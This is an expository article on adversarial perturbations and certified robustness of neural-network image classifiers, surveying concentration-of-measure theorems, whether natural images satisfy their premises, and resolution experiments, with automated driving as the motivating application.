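# Certified Robustness of Image Classifiers in High Dimensions and Its Use in Automated Driving

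## Adversarial perturbations and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, often too faint for a person to see, chosen to make the classifier answer wrongly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Research on certified robustness tries to rule out such changes with a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the classifier's answer for one given image.

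Automated vehicles use cameras to recognize signs, lanes and other road users, which makes them an obvious application for such proofs. It is hard to determine how far a proof about pixel values applies to a real street, and stating the question precisely requires exact definitions of "small change" and "robust".

### Images as points, and the size of a change

A digital image is a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the input dimension, d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. With each value scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), the image is a single point in a d-dimensional space. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the surface between regions is the decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to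 the image that moves its point across this boundary.

Most of the literature measures the size of a perturbation with one of two norms, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. The l2 norm is straight-line length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A norm and a limit on it together define a threat model, which is the exact set of changes that the analyst assumes an attacker, or nature, can make.

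The two norms give very different numbers for the same change, so a radius means very little without its norm and image size. If every value moves by an amount a, the l-infinity size is a and the l2 size is a times √d, where √d is about 388 for the picture above. A common limit in research is 8/255 on every value, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For the picture above, the l2 size of this change is 0.0314 × 388, or about 12.2. For a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels (d = 3,072), it is only about 1.7. An l2 change of 1 spread evenly over the large picture moves each value by 0.0026, about two thirds of one grey level. The same l2 limit also allows an attacker to change a single value from dark to full brightness and leave the rest unchanged.

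### Random noise and the worst direction

Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of the d values by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above some threshold. If each value changes by one grey level, 1/255, and the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the total typically moves by √d/255, about 1.5. If an attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by d/255, about 590. This is 388 times as far, although the change to the image is equally faint.

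The same factor appears for l2 changes, whatever the weights are. The most damaging direction is along the list of weights, w. A random direction in d dimensions has on average only 1/d of its squared length along any chosen line, so a random step typically makes 1/√d of the progress of an equally long step along w. If an image is at l2 distance 1 from the boundary, an attacker needs a step of length 1, while random noise needs a length of around 388 to have a fair chance of crossing. Noise of that length changes a typical value by the whole range from dark to bright, which would destroy the picture.

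*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) popularized this arithmetic, in which many tiny changes under an l-infinity limit add up to one large change in the score. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calculates the step for a score w·x with its threshold at zero. Changing every value by 2|w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, each in the direction that pushes the score toward zero, exactly reverses the score. When there are many weights of similar size, the divisor is large, so each value changes very little. If a few weights dominate, the gap between noise and attack under the l-infinity norm shrinks. Accordingly, Franceschi (2018) assumed random weights when deriving the √d scaling for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*.

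*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the √d relation to nonlinear classifiers, such as neural networks, but only when the decision boundary curves slightly near the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that the two lay on different linear pieces, with more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear score is therefore a good guide to the size of the gap between random noise and adversarial attacks, but it does not explain why trained networks have boundaries so close to ordinary images.

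The gap is easy to observe. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked each correctly classified image by stepping in the direction that most increased the network's error, and recorded the shortest step that changed the classification. For each image where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes, drawn from a ball with a radius five or ten times the length of that step. For the small images, they trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of classes, and the table gives medians over those pairs. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used two existing networks.

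| Test images | d | Open to attack | Any of 2,000 random changes worked, 5× size | Same, 10× size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | 1.4% |

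The last two columns count an image if at least one of 2,000 draws succeeded, so the chance of success per draw is much lower than the figures shown. In *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, a talk on this work, Sutton (2024) showed an image of an aeroplane that was misclassified in 4 of 2,000 noisy copies. The drop from the small images to ImageNet fits the theory, though the networks and tasks differ as well as the dimension.

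Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance ε and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ, the chance that one draw crosses is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2). When δ is ten times ε and d = 150,528, this bound is below 10⁻³²⁸. With the same ratio, it is about one in ten million for CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the 40.6% in the table. Curved boundaries may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance because it searched only one direction. If the true distance were half as long, five or six draws in 2,000 would cross a flat boundary.

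Training on noisy images did not help either. When Sutton and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.5 to every value during training, the bird-versus-cat network's accuracy on test images fell from 85.2% to 81.5%, and the share of those images vulnerable to attack rose from 90% to 98%.

Noise tolerance is useful in a camera system, which encounters plenty of noise, but it is almost no evidence of robustness in the worst case. A classifier could correctly label nearly all of thousands of noisy copies of every test image and still fail on almost any image an attacker chooses to alter.

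### Discovery, and a run of broken defences

Two groups independently discovered the problem in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, online version 2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, approached it from computer security, where spammers had long been rewording messages to get past filters. Earlier methods worked only on linear and similarly simple classifiers, but theirs worked on any classifier whose score has a gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. The attack repeatedly steps along the gradient while staying within a fixed distance of the original input. For a linear score, the gradient is w. They demonstrated the method on handwritten digits and then on detectors of malicious PDF files, which it evaded easily. They also described how an attacker with no access to the classifier could train a substitute on similar data and attack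 that.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest l2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping all values between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, the leading image network of the time, the changes to 64 randomly chosen images averaged 0.0065 per value (root mean square), less than two grey levels. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per value made two small networks misclassify every training image, whereas random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. Even at a noise level of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, about half the answers were right. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the adversarial images.

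Researchers soon proposed defences, but most did not last. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how methods that clean up the input or try to detect tampering are shown to stop the known attacks, until a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens them. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, has become the standard empirical defence, but it also lacks a guarantee because the attack used in training only approximates the worst case. When an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within the limit or the search missed one, and the failure does not show which. Only a proof that covers every change in the threat model can distinguish the two cases, which is why part of the field turned to certificates.

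### Four kinds of accuracy

Take a set of test images with known labels and fix a threat model, for instance all l2 changes up to 0.5. Four different shares then go by the name of accuracy:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change in the threat model.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it gets right even after the attacks someone actually tried.
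- Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which a proof of stability exists at the stated radius.

Robust accuracy is the one that matters, and it is usually out of reach. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, note that finding the exact distance at which a network first fails is NP-hard, so the running time of every known exact method can explode as networks grow. The last two measures trap it between them:

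certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

If the classifier labels an image correctly and a proof shows that no allowed change alters the label, the image counts towards robust accuracy. Any image that counts towards robust accuracy also survives testing, because no attack limited to allowed changes can make the classifier mislabel it.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, an attack succeeds on 250 of those, and a prover certifies 480. Robust accuracy on this test set is then between 48% and 65%. The remaining 170 correctly classified images were neither broken by the attack nor certified by the prover, so their robustness is unknown. A better attack would lower the upper bound and a sharper proof would raise the lower one, without any change to the classifier. Empirical robust accuracy therefore depends on the Strength of the attack. With the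 simple attack in the table above, ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 70.8% to about 4%, and a more thorough search could only lower it further. The two bounds must also use the same images, norm and radius, which published comparisons do not always do.

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore excludes images with stable but wrong answers.

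### Three definitions of an adversarial example

"Makes the classifier answer wrongly" hides an ambiguity, because an altered image has two labels it could be wrong about: that of the original and its own. Write f for the classifier's answer, c for the true label, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out three definitions in use:

- Changed prediction: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The answer is different from before.
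- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered image as it now is.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original.

If the classifier labels the original image correctly, and the change is too small to alter what the image shows, then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so the three definitions coincide. This is nearly always the case when the classifier is accurate and the changes are faint, so researchers don't need to choose between the definitions in most experiments.

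The three definitions disagree when either condition fails. Suppose a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit, and a slight change makes it read "stop". This is a successful attack under the definition that only requires the prediction to change, but not under the other two. Or suppose someone alters a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8. A classifier that still answers "3" is now wrong, although its prediction hasn't changed. One that switches to "8" is right, but still counts as fooled under the first and third definitions.

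The choice of definition matters most for theorems. A perfect classifier has no error region, so it cannot have adversarial examples under the second definition, and a proof that they are unavoidable must assume that the classifier already makes some mistakes. Under the other two definitions, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples at the boundary between two true classes. Certificates use the first definition because proving that a prediction is stable does not require knowing the true label.

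## The argument that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

By 2018 so many defences had failed that several groups of researchers asked whether any classifier could resist small changes to its input. They proved geometric theorems that hold for every classifier, however it is designed or trained, provided that the images are spread over a high-dimensional space in a certain way. The theorems all rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial size. If the region where the classifier gives some other answer, or the region where it is wrong, is that large, then a small change to nearly any image can make the classifier fail.

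### Expansion and isoperimetry

The ε-expansion of a set contains the set and every point within distance ε of it. On a globe, the northern hemisphere covers half the surface. Expanding it by 1% of the globe's radius adds a thin strip south of the equator and raises its share to 50.5%.

In high dimensions, the same strip covers almost the whole southern half. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values, that is 0.0026. A point's height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly all of the surface lies within 0.01 of the equator. A half sphere expanded by 0.01 therefore covers at least 99.97% of the surface. This expansion is small compared with the distance between two random points, which is typically 1.41.

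Any set covering at least half of the sphere's surface has an ε-expansion at least as large as that of a half sphere. This is the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, which goes back to the mathematician Paul Lévy. It is related to the more familiar fact that a circle has the shortest border of any shape with the same area.

### The theorem for the sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this inequality into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose that all inputs lie on the sphere, and pick one class, k. Let U be the highest density of the class relative to an even spread: U = 1 if its members cover the whole sphere evenly, and U = 100 if they crowd together a hundred times more tightly somewhere. Suppose also that the classifier answers "k" on at most half of the sphere. The proof has four steps:

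1. The region where the classifier gives any other answer, A, covers at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of A is at least as large as that of a half sphere, which covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the surface.
3. A member of class k is safe only if it lies outside A, so that its label is correct, and also more than ε away from A, so that no step of length ε changes the label. All safe points are therefore outside the expansion, in an area of at most √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).
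4. The class is at most U times as dense there as an even spread, so at most U · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of its members are safe.

The classifier mislabels all the other members, either without any change or after a step of at most ε. The proof uses distance along the surface. The straight line between two points is shorter, so the result also holds for the l2 norm.

With d = 150,528 and ε = 0.01, at most 0.034% of an evenly spread class is safe. With ε = 0.02, at most about 5% is safe even if U is a trillion. The proof does not depend on the shape of A or how the classifier works, so a better network or training method cannot raise these limits.

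### From the sphere to the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a d-dimensional cube, where no single shape corresponds to the half sphere because the shape that expands least depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a result about the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. In a standard Gaussian of any dimension, the sets of a given probability that expand least are those on one side of a flat cut. If a set has probability at least one half, expanding it by a distance t gives a set with probability at least Φ(t), the chance that a standard normal variable is below t.

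We can carry this over to the cube by replacing each coordinate z of a Gaussian point with Φ(z), which lies between 0 and 1. The resulting points are spread evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so the map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore covers at least as much as expanding the corresponding Gaussian set by √(2π)·ε, so a set with half the cube's volume grows to a volume of at least Φ(√(2π)·ε).

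The standard estimate for the tail of the normal distribution is 1 − Φ(t) ≤ exp(−t²/2)/(√(2π)·t). Putting in t = √(2π)·ε leaves at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube uncovered. Steps 3 and 4 of the sphere proof then go through as before. The probability that a random member of class k is misclassified, or open to attack within l2 distance ε, is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is again the highest density of the class, on a scale where an even spread over the cube has density 1. The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent. This is a misprint, as the derivation shows and as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note.

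For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is about 99.3%. Two random points of a 150,528-dimensional cube lie about 158 apart, so a step of 1 is less than 1% of the typical distance. Dimension matters, even though it does not appear in the formula, because distances in the cube grow with d while the step that suffices for an attack stays the same.

However, the case U = 1 makes the theorem look stronger than it is. A class spread evenly over the whole cube cannot fit into the half that the classifier assigns to it, so the classifier mislabels at least half of the class's images even without an attack. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the class, U must be at least 2. At U = 2, the probability for such a classifier is still 98.6%, and all of it comes from attacks on correctly labelled images.

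Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for sparse changes, in which the attacker may alter at most m values, each by any amount. The probability is at least 1 − 2U · exp(−m²/d). With U = 2, altering 1,000 of the 150,528 values is enough for 99.5% of the class.

### Why the bound is weak for l-infinity changes

A change with l2 norm at most ε also has l-infinity norm at most ε, so the cube theorem holds for the l-infinity norm with the same bound. But an l-infinity limit of 1 lets every pixel value move across the whole range from dark to bright, so an attacker could replace the image with any other. At 8/255, the usual limit in research, the formula gives a lower bound of about −4, which is useless because a probability is never negative.

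Shafahi and colleagues point out that the l-infinity expansions of some sets nearly match the bound, so there is little room to improve it. One example is a classifier whose answer depends only on whether a single value is above or below ½. At a limit of 8/255, an attacker can change its answer for only about 6% of evenly spread points. The same classifier is fragile in l2 terms, since every point is within 0.5 of the boundary, a tiny distance compared with 158.

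The earlier example of a classifier that adds up all the values with weights of +1 and −1 behaves very differently. Its total has a standard deviation of 112 over evenly spread points. An attacker who changes each value by one grey level can shift the total by 590, which is enough to overturn nearly every answer. Vulnerability to l-infinity changes therefore depends heavily on how a classifier combines its inputs, and a theorem about all classifiers does not take this into account.

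When there are many classes, the bound can be sharpened by using the actual volume of the class region instead of the limit of one half. If a class evenly fills a region with a thousandth of the cube's volume, and the classifier labels the whole region correctly, the sharper bound implies that at least 23% of the class's members are open to attack at 8/255.

### Starting from a small error rate

In the theorems so far, an attacker succeeds whenever the classifier's answer changes. Other researchers started with the inputs that a classifier already misclassifies and asked how far a typical input is from the nearest of these.

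Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this on artificial data where the right answer is always known. Each input lay on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task was to tell which sphere it was on. Comparing the input's length with 1.15 solves the task. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones.

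They then searched for errors with an attack that moved only along the sphere, so the true class never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors after training.

A simpler network showed how such rare errors can be so near. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of 500 axes, and it made no errors if and only if every coefficient lay between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network met this condition. With a million training points, most coefficients fell outside the range. The number was 325 according to the paper's text, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and 394 according to a caption, with an estimated rate of 10⁻¹¹. A random point's length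 is spread over all 500 axes, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point along an axis with a bad coefficient, so that the other axes no longer offset its effect.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that no classifier with the same error rate could do much better. Of all error regions with a given share of the sphere, the one farthest from the average point is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In high dimensions, even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For d = 500, this is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at one in ten million. Doubling the distance from 0.10 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to under two in a million. They trained 60 networks of three designs,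 one with 29 million parameters, and measured distances close to this limit wherever the error rate was high enough to estimate.

On these data, points are close to errors if the classifier makes any errors at all, and a classifier that makes none is safe from attacks along the sphere. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the result shows that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples, but this does not fit the simpler network that made no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a way to construct a robust classifier for the two spheres.

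The Gaussian version of the argument is closer to real images, because Gaussian noise is easy to add to a photograph. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) considered copies of one image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each value. If a share μ of the copies falls in the error region, at least half of all copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For an error rate of 1%, that distance is 2.33σ. With σ = 0.1, it is 0.23, while a noisy copy of a small 32 × 32 photograph is typically 5.54 from the original. For the larger picture, the typical distance from the original is about 39, and the distance to an error is still 0.23.

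The theorem covers only the noisy copies, and its formula is exact for the clean image only if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for small photographs and for ImageNet and found that most test images were close to the flat-boundary prediction. Adversarially trained networks departed from it most, with boundaries farther from the images than predicted. For the noisy copies, all five networks they measured were already near the theoretical optimum.

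This also explains why tests with random noise are poor evidence of robustness. For at least half of the noisy copies to be at least 1 away from any error when σ = 0.1, the error rate in noise must be below 10⁻²³, which is far too low to confirm by sampling. Certificates based on voting over noisy copies rely on the same Gaussian fact.

### Generalizations

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved the result using only the concentration function α(b), without needing to know the exact shape of the worst set. This function is the largest probability that can remain uncovered after a set with probability at least one half expands by a distance b.

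Let E be the error region, and suppose its probability is greater than α(b₁). Then expanding E by b₁ gives a region that contains more than half of the probability. If it didn't, the points outside it would have probability at least half, and expanding that outside set by b₁ would cover all but at most α(b₁) of the probability. The expanded outside set would then overlap E, so some point outside the region would be within b₁ of an error, which is a contradiction. Since the region contains more than half of the probability, expanding it by a further b₂ covers all but at most α(b₂).

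In spaces known as normal Lévy families, α shrinks exponentially in b²d when typical distances are scaled to about 1. Examples are the sphere, the cube, the Gaussian, and any list of independent values if distance is the number of values changed. In all of them, if the error rate stays constant as d grows, the distance from nearly every input to the nearest error is at most about 1/√d of the typical distance between inputs. For 150,528 independent values and a 1% error rate, changing about 1,180 values is enough to move 99% of inputs into the error region. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so this number does not apply directly to photographs.

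Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to allow for such structure. They assumed that a smooth generator turns independent Gaussian numbers, called latent variables, into an image. Smooth here means that moving the latent variables by some distance moves the image at most L times as far. If no class has more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within distance η is at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)). At η = 2L, this bound is 83%.

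Whether 2L is small depends on the generator. After scaling, the size of a typical image is about the square root of the number of latent variables. With L = 1, a change of 2 is therefore 2% of the image's size if there are 10,000 latent variables, but 20% if there are 100, which is large enough to see. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many adversarial perturbations, which helps explain why attacks transfer between networks.

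A more recent theorem makes no assumption about how images are distributed. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, fixes a single input and applies an isoperimetric inequality to rotations of it. The network's weights are drawn at random, so the result concerns untrained networks. The bound is also weak for the convolutional networks used on images, because its dimension is the number of values at each position, which is only three for a colour photograph.

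### The premises

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends on four things, and the other theorems replace some of them:

- Each class has a bounded density over the whole space, so that U does not grow exponentially with d. Gilmer, Ford, Fawzi and their colleagues assume a specific distribution instead.
- The classifier gives no more than half of the volume to the class in question. At most one class can break this rule, so it is a mild condition.
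- The space concentrates fast. This is a proven fact for even spreads over the sphere and the cube, but not for the distribution of photographs.
- A changed prediction counts as a failure even where the true class has changed too. The theorems that start from an error rate do without this premise, but they need a classifier that makes some mistakes.

The bounded density is a much stronger assumption than it sounds. Suppose every value in the images of one class stays within 90% of the brightness range, and the class fills that smaller cube evenly. With d = 150,528, U is about 10⁶⁸⁸⁸, and the bound is empty until ε reaches 71, an average change of 47 grey levels per value. An empty bound leaves open the possibility that a classifier could protect the class by assigning it the smaller cube and a margin around it, if no other class occupies that space, but it does not prove that the class is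 safe.

Another theorem by Shafahi and colleagues shows that high dimension alone doesn't make the bound strong. Suppose every image is enlarged by turning each pixel into a block of b × b identical pixels. The dimension grows by a factor of b², but all l2 distances between images, and the step needed to fool every possible classifier, grow by a factor of b. A classifier for large images can handle small ones if they are enlarged first, and a classifier for small images can handle large ones if each block is averaged, so neither task can be fundamentally harder to defend. The bound's strength depends instead on how much of the space the images use.

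A classifier might also avoid the theorem's conclusion by abstaining on most of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues accept this, but note that an attacker could still cause harm by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

### When the true class changes too

The fourth premise determines what the cube theorem can prove about machines. The theorem applies to a perfect classifier as it does to any other division of the cube. With U = 2, at least 98.6% of a class lies within distance 1 of a point that the perfect classifier correctly labels as another class. Under these premises, the true classes are so close together that robustness at radius 1 would be undesirable.

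The theorem places no limits on how labels are assigned, so it also applies to people classifying photographs. Its conclusion seems absurd in their case, since people do not see a stop sign turn into something else when each pixel value changes by a fraction of a grey level. Fawzi and colleagues concluded from their own bound that either small changes fool people too, or smooth generators with many latent variables do not describe natural images.

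The same reasoning gives a lower bound on U. An l2 change of 10 moves each value of the larger picture by less than seven grey levels if spread evenly, or turns about 33 pixels from black to white if concentrated. Suppose people would still recognize at least half of all stop sign photographts after any such change. By the cube theorem, U must then be at least about 10¹³⁸ for that class. Whatever the value of U, the theorem's bound applies to people as well as machines, so it never implies that a machine must do worse than people on the same images, and it cannot explain why networks misclassify images that people recognize.

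This objection does not apply to the arguments from error rates, because they use the error-region definition. If people supply the true labels, they make no errors, so human vision does not contradict these arguments. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) makes the same distinction between results that start from ordinary test errors and results that hold even for a classifier with no test errors.

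If the data concentrate, a classifier can avoid having errors close to most images only by making almost no errors. On a sphere with 150,528 dimensions, an average distance of 0.1 to the nearest error would require an error rate of around 10⁻³²⁹. The argument therefore depends on whether photographs concentrate as points on the sphere do. Gilmer and colleagues already doubted this for handwritten digits, where a region with 1% of the images could lie much farther from the rest than a trained network's errors did. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound by itself probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

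## Whether natural images satisfy the argument's premises

The theorems about high-dimensional spaces apply only if images are spread widely enough through the space, and photographs are not. Researchers have estimated that a class of photographs takes up so little volume that the cube theorem gives no useful bound. Yet networks still become easier to attack as resolution rises, and the reason is not settled.

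### What a robust classifier requires of the data

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) concluded that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class of images must be localized, meaning that nearly all its members lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension.

They scale the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1, well away from its edge. Suppose a classifier has a robust error of at most δ, which means that an attacker who can move each image by an l2 distance ε causes a wrong answer on at most a share δ of them. The proof has four steps:

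1. The robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the region where the classifier gives that class's label.
2. An image of this class is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies in A. Let S be the set of all points with this property. S contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Putting a ball of radius ε around every point of S gives a larger set that still lies in A. By the Brunn-Minkowski theorem, the d-th root of this larger set's volume is at least the d-th root of S's volume plus the d-th root of the small ball's volume. So vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ vol(S)^(1/d) + ε · vol(B)^(1/d), where B is the ball of radius 1.
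4. A lies inside B, so vol(B) is at least vol(A). Substituting and rearranging gives vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · vol(A), which is at most e^(−εd) · vol(A).

In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies close to its boundary, so for ε = 0.01 and d = 150,528, the safe interior S fills less than 10⁻⁶⁵³ of A.

This condition is weaker than it looks because ε is a fraction of the ball's radius. The smallest ball around the cube of all possible images has a radius of 194 when d = 150,528, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to an l2 change of about 1.9 in pixel values. The ball has about e^(0.73d) times the cube's volume, so a class could fill the whole cube and still take up a vanishingly small fraction of the ball.

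Localization is also not enough for robustness, since two classes could share the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a region that holds at least 1 − δ of its members, and at most a share γ of its members lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It gives a class's label to every point within ε of that class's region, unless the point is also within ε of another class's region. A perturbation of size ε cannot bring an image that is more than 2ε from the other regions to within ε of them. The proof uses the distances between regions, not their volumes.

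An example on the sphere shows why the earlier theorem does not cover such data. Points in the first class have distances from a fixed point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut separates the two classes. In any high dimension, a step of 0.01 can change the label of only about 10% of the first class and almost none of the second. For an evenly spread class, the same step left almost no member safe. The sphere theorem does not apply to the first class because its density has no upper limit.

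Both results concern what exists, and neither provides a way to find a robust classifier for real photographs.

### How much of the space photographs fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localization on three image datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

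They estimated the volume of each class by drawing a box around all its images. The sides of the box followed the class's principal components, the perpendicular directions that successively capture the most variation. The volume is the product of the side lengths, and the localization rate λ is minus the logarithm of the volume, divided by d. A rate of λ means the box has the same volume as a cube with sides of e^(−λ). If λ stays constant as d grows, the volume shrinks exponentially.

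| Average λ of a class | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 | All classes together, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

The rate rose with resolution in every case. For VegSeed, the equivalent cube's sides shrank from 45% to 5% of the full brightness range. The last column shows that most of the localization is common to all the images in a dataset. Photographs of seeds fill little of the space, whatever kind of seed they show, so these rates provide little information about how well the classes are separated.

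The estimate has serious weaknesses. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has 300 images per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and recompressing the originals, including 100 variants of each VegSeed image. They call this a numerical device and do not claim that the variants represent the class. A new photograph of the same kind of seed could easily fall outside the box.

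At 96 × 96, the number of images also barely exceeds the number of dimensions, which makes the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. For independent Gaussian data, the standard formula gives a resulting error in λ of about 0.4 for 96 × 96 images and 0.03 for 32 × 32 images. This error could explain part of the rise but not most of it. The box is larger than the set of images inside it, which causes an error in the other direction.

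Even large errors in these estimates would not make the cube theorem's bound informative. If a class lies in a box of volume e^(−λd), its highest density U is at least e^(λd), and the bound rises above zero only when πε² is about as large as λd. For Food-30 at 64 × 64, λ is 1.53 and d is 12,288, so ε must reach about 77, although two random points in this cube are only about 45 apart. Attacks on the most robust network for these images needed an l2 distance of about 2. The bound would be informative at that distance only if λ were less than a thousandth of the estimate.

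### Attacks at higher resolution

An empty bound leaves the question open, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran experiments. They shrank each image to four sizes, from 64 × 64 (d = 12,288) to 400 × 400 (d = 480,000), so that d varied while the subject stayed the same. They then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of dataset, size, network design and defence. The designs were three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Each network used adversarial training, JPEG compression, a denoising network or no defence.

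The attack followed the gradient until the network's classification changed. For each network, the team recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust of the 16 networks at the smallest and largest sizes, converted into a typical change in grey levels and an l2 distance.

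| Dataset | Grey levels, 64 × 64 | Grey levels, 400 × 400 | l2 distance, 64 × 64 | l2 distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Larger images needed much fainter, though more localized, changes. This trend held for every dataset and at every success rate. Larger images were easier to attack in terms of the change per value, but the l2 distance needed was 1.3 to 2.7 times greater at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64. Distances between images grow by a factor of about 6.25 over the same range, so the attack became smaller relative to those distances. A certificate with a fixed l2 radius would therefore not necessarily be harder to obtain for the larger images.

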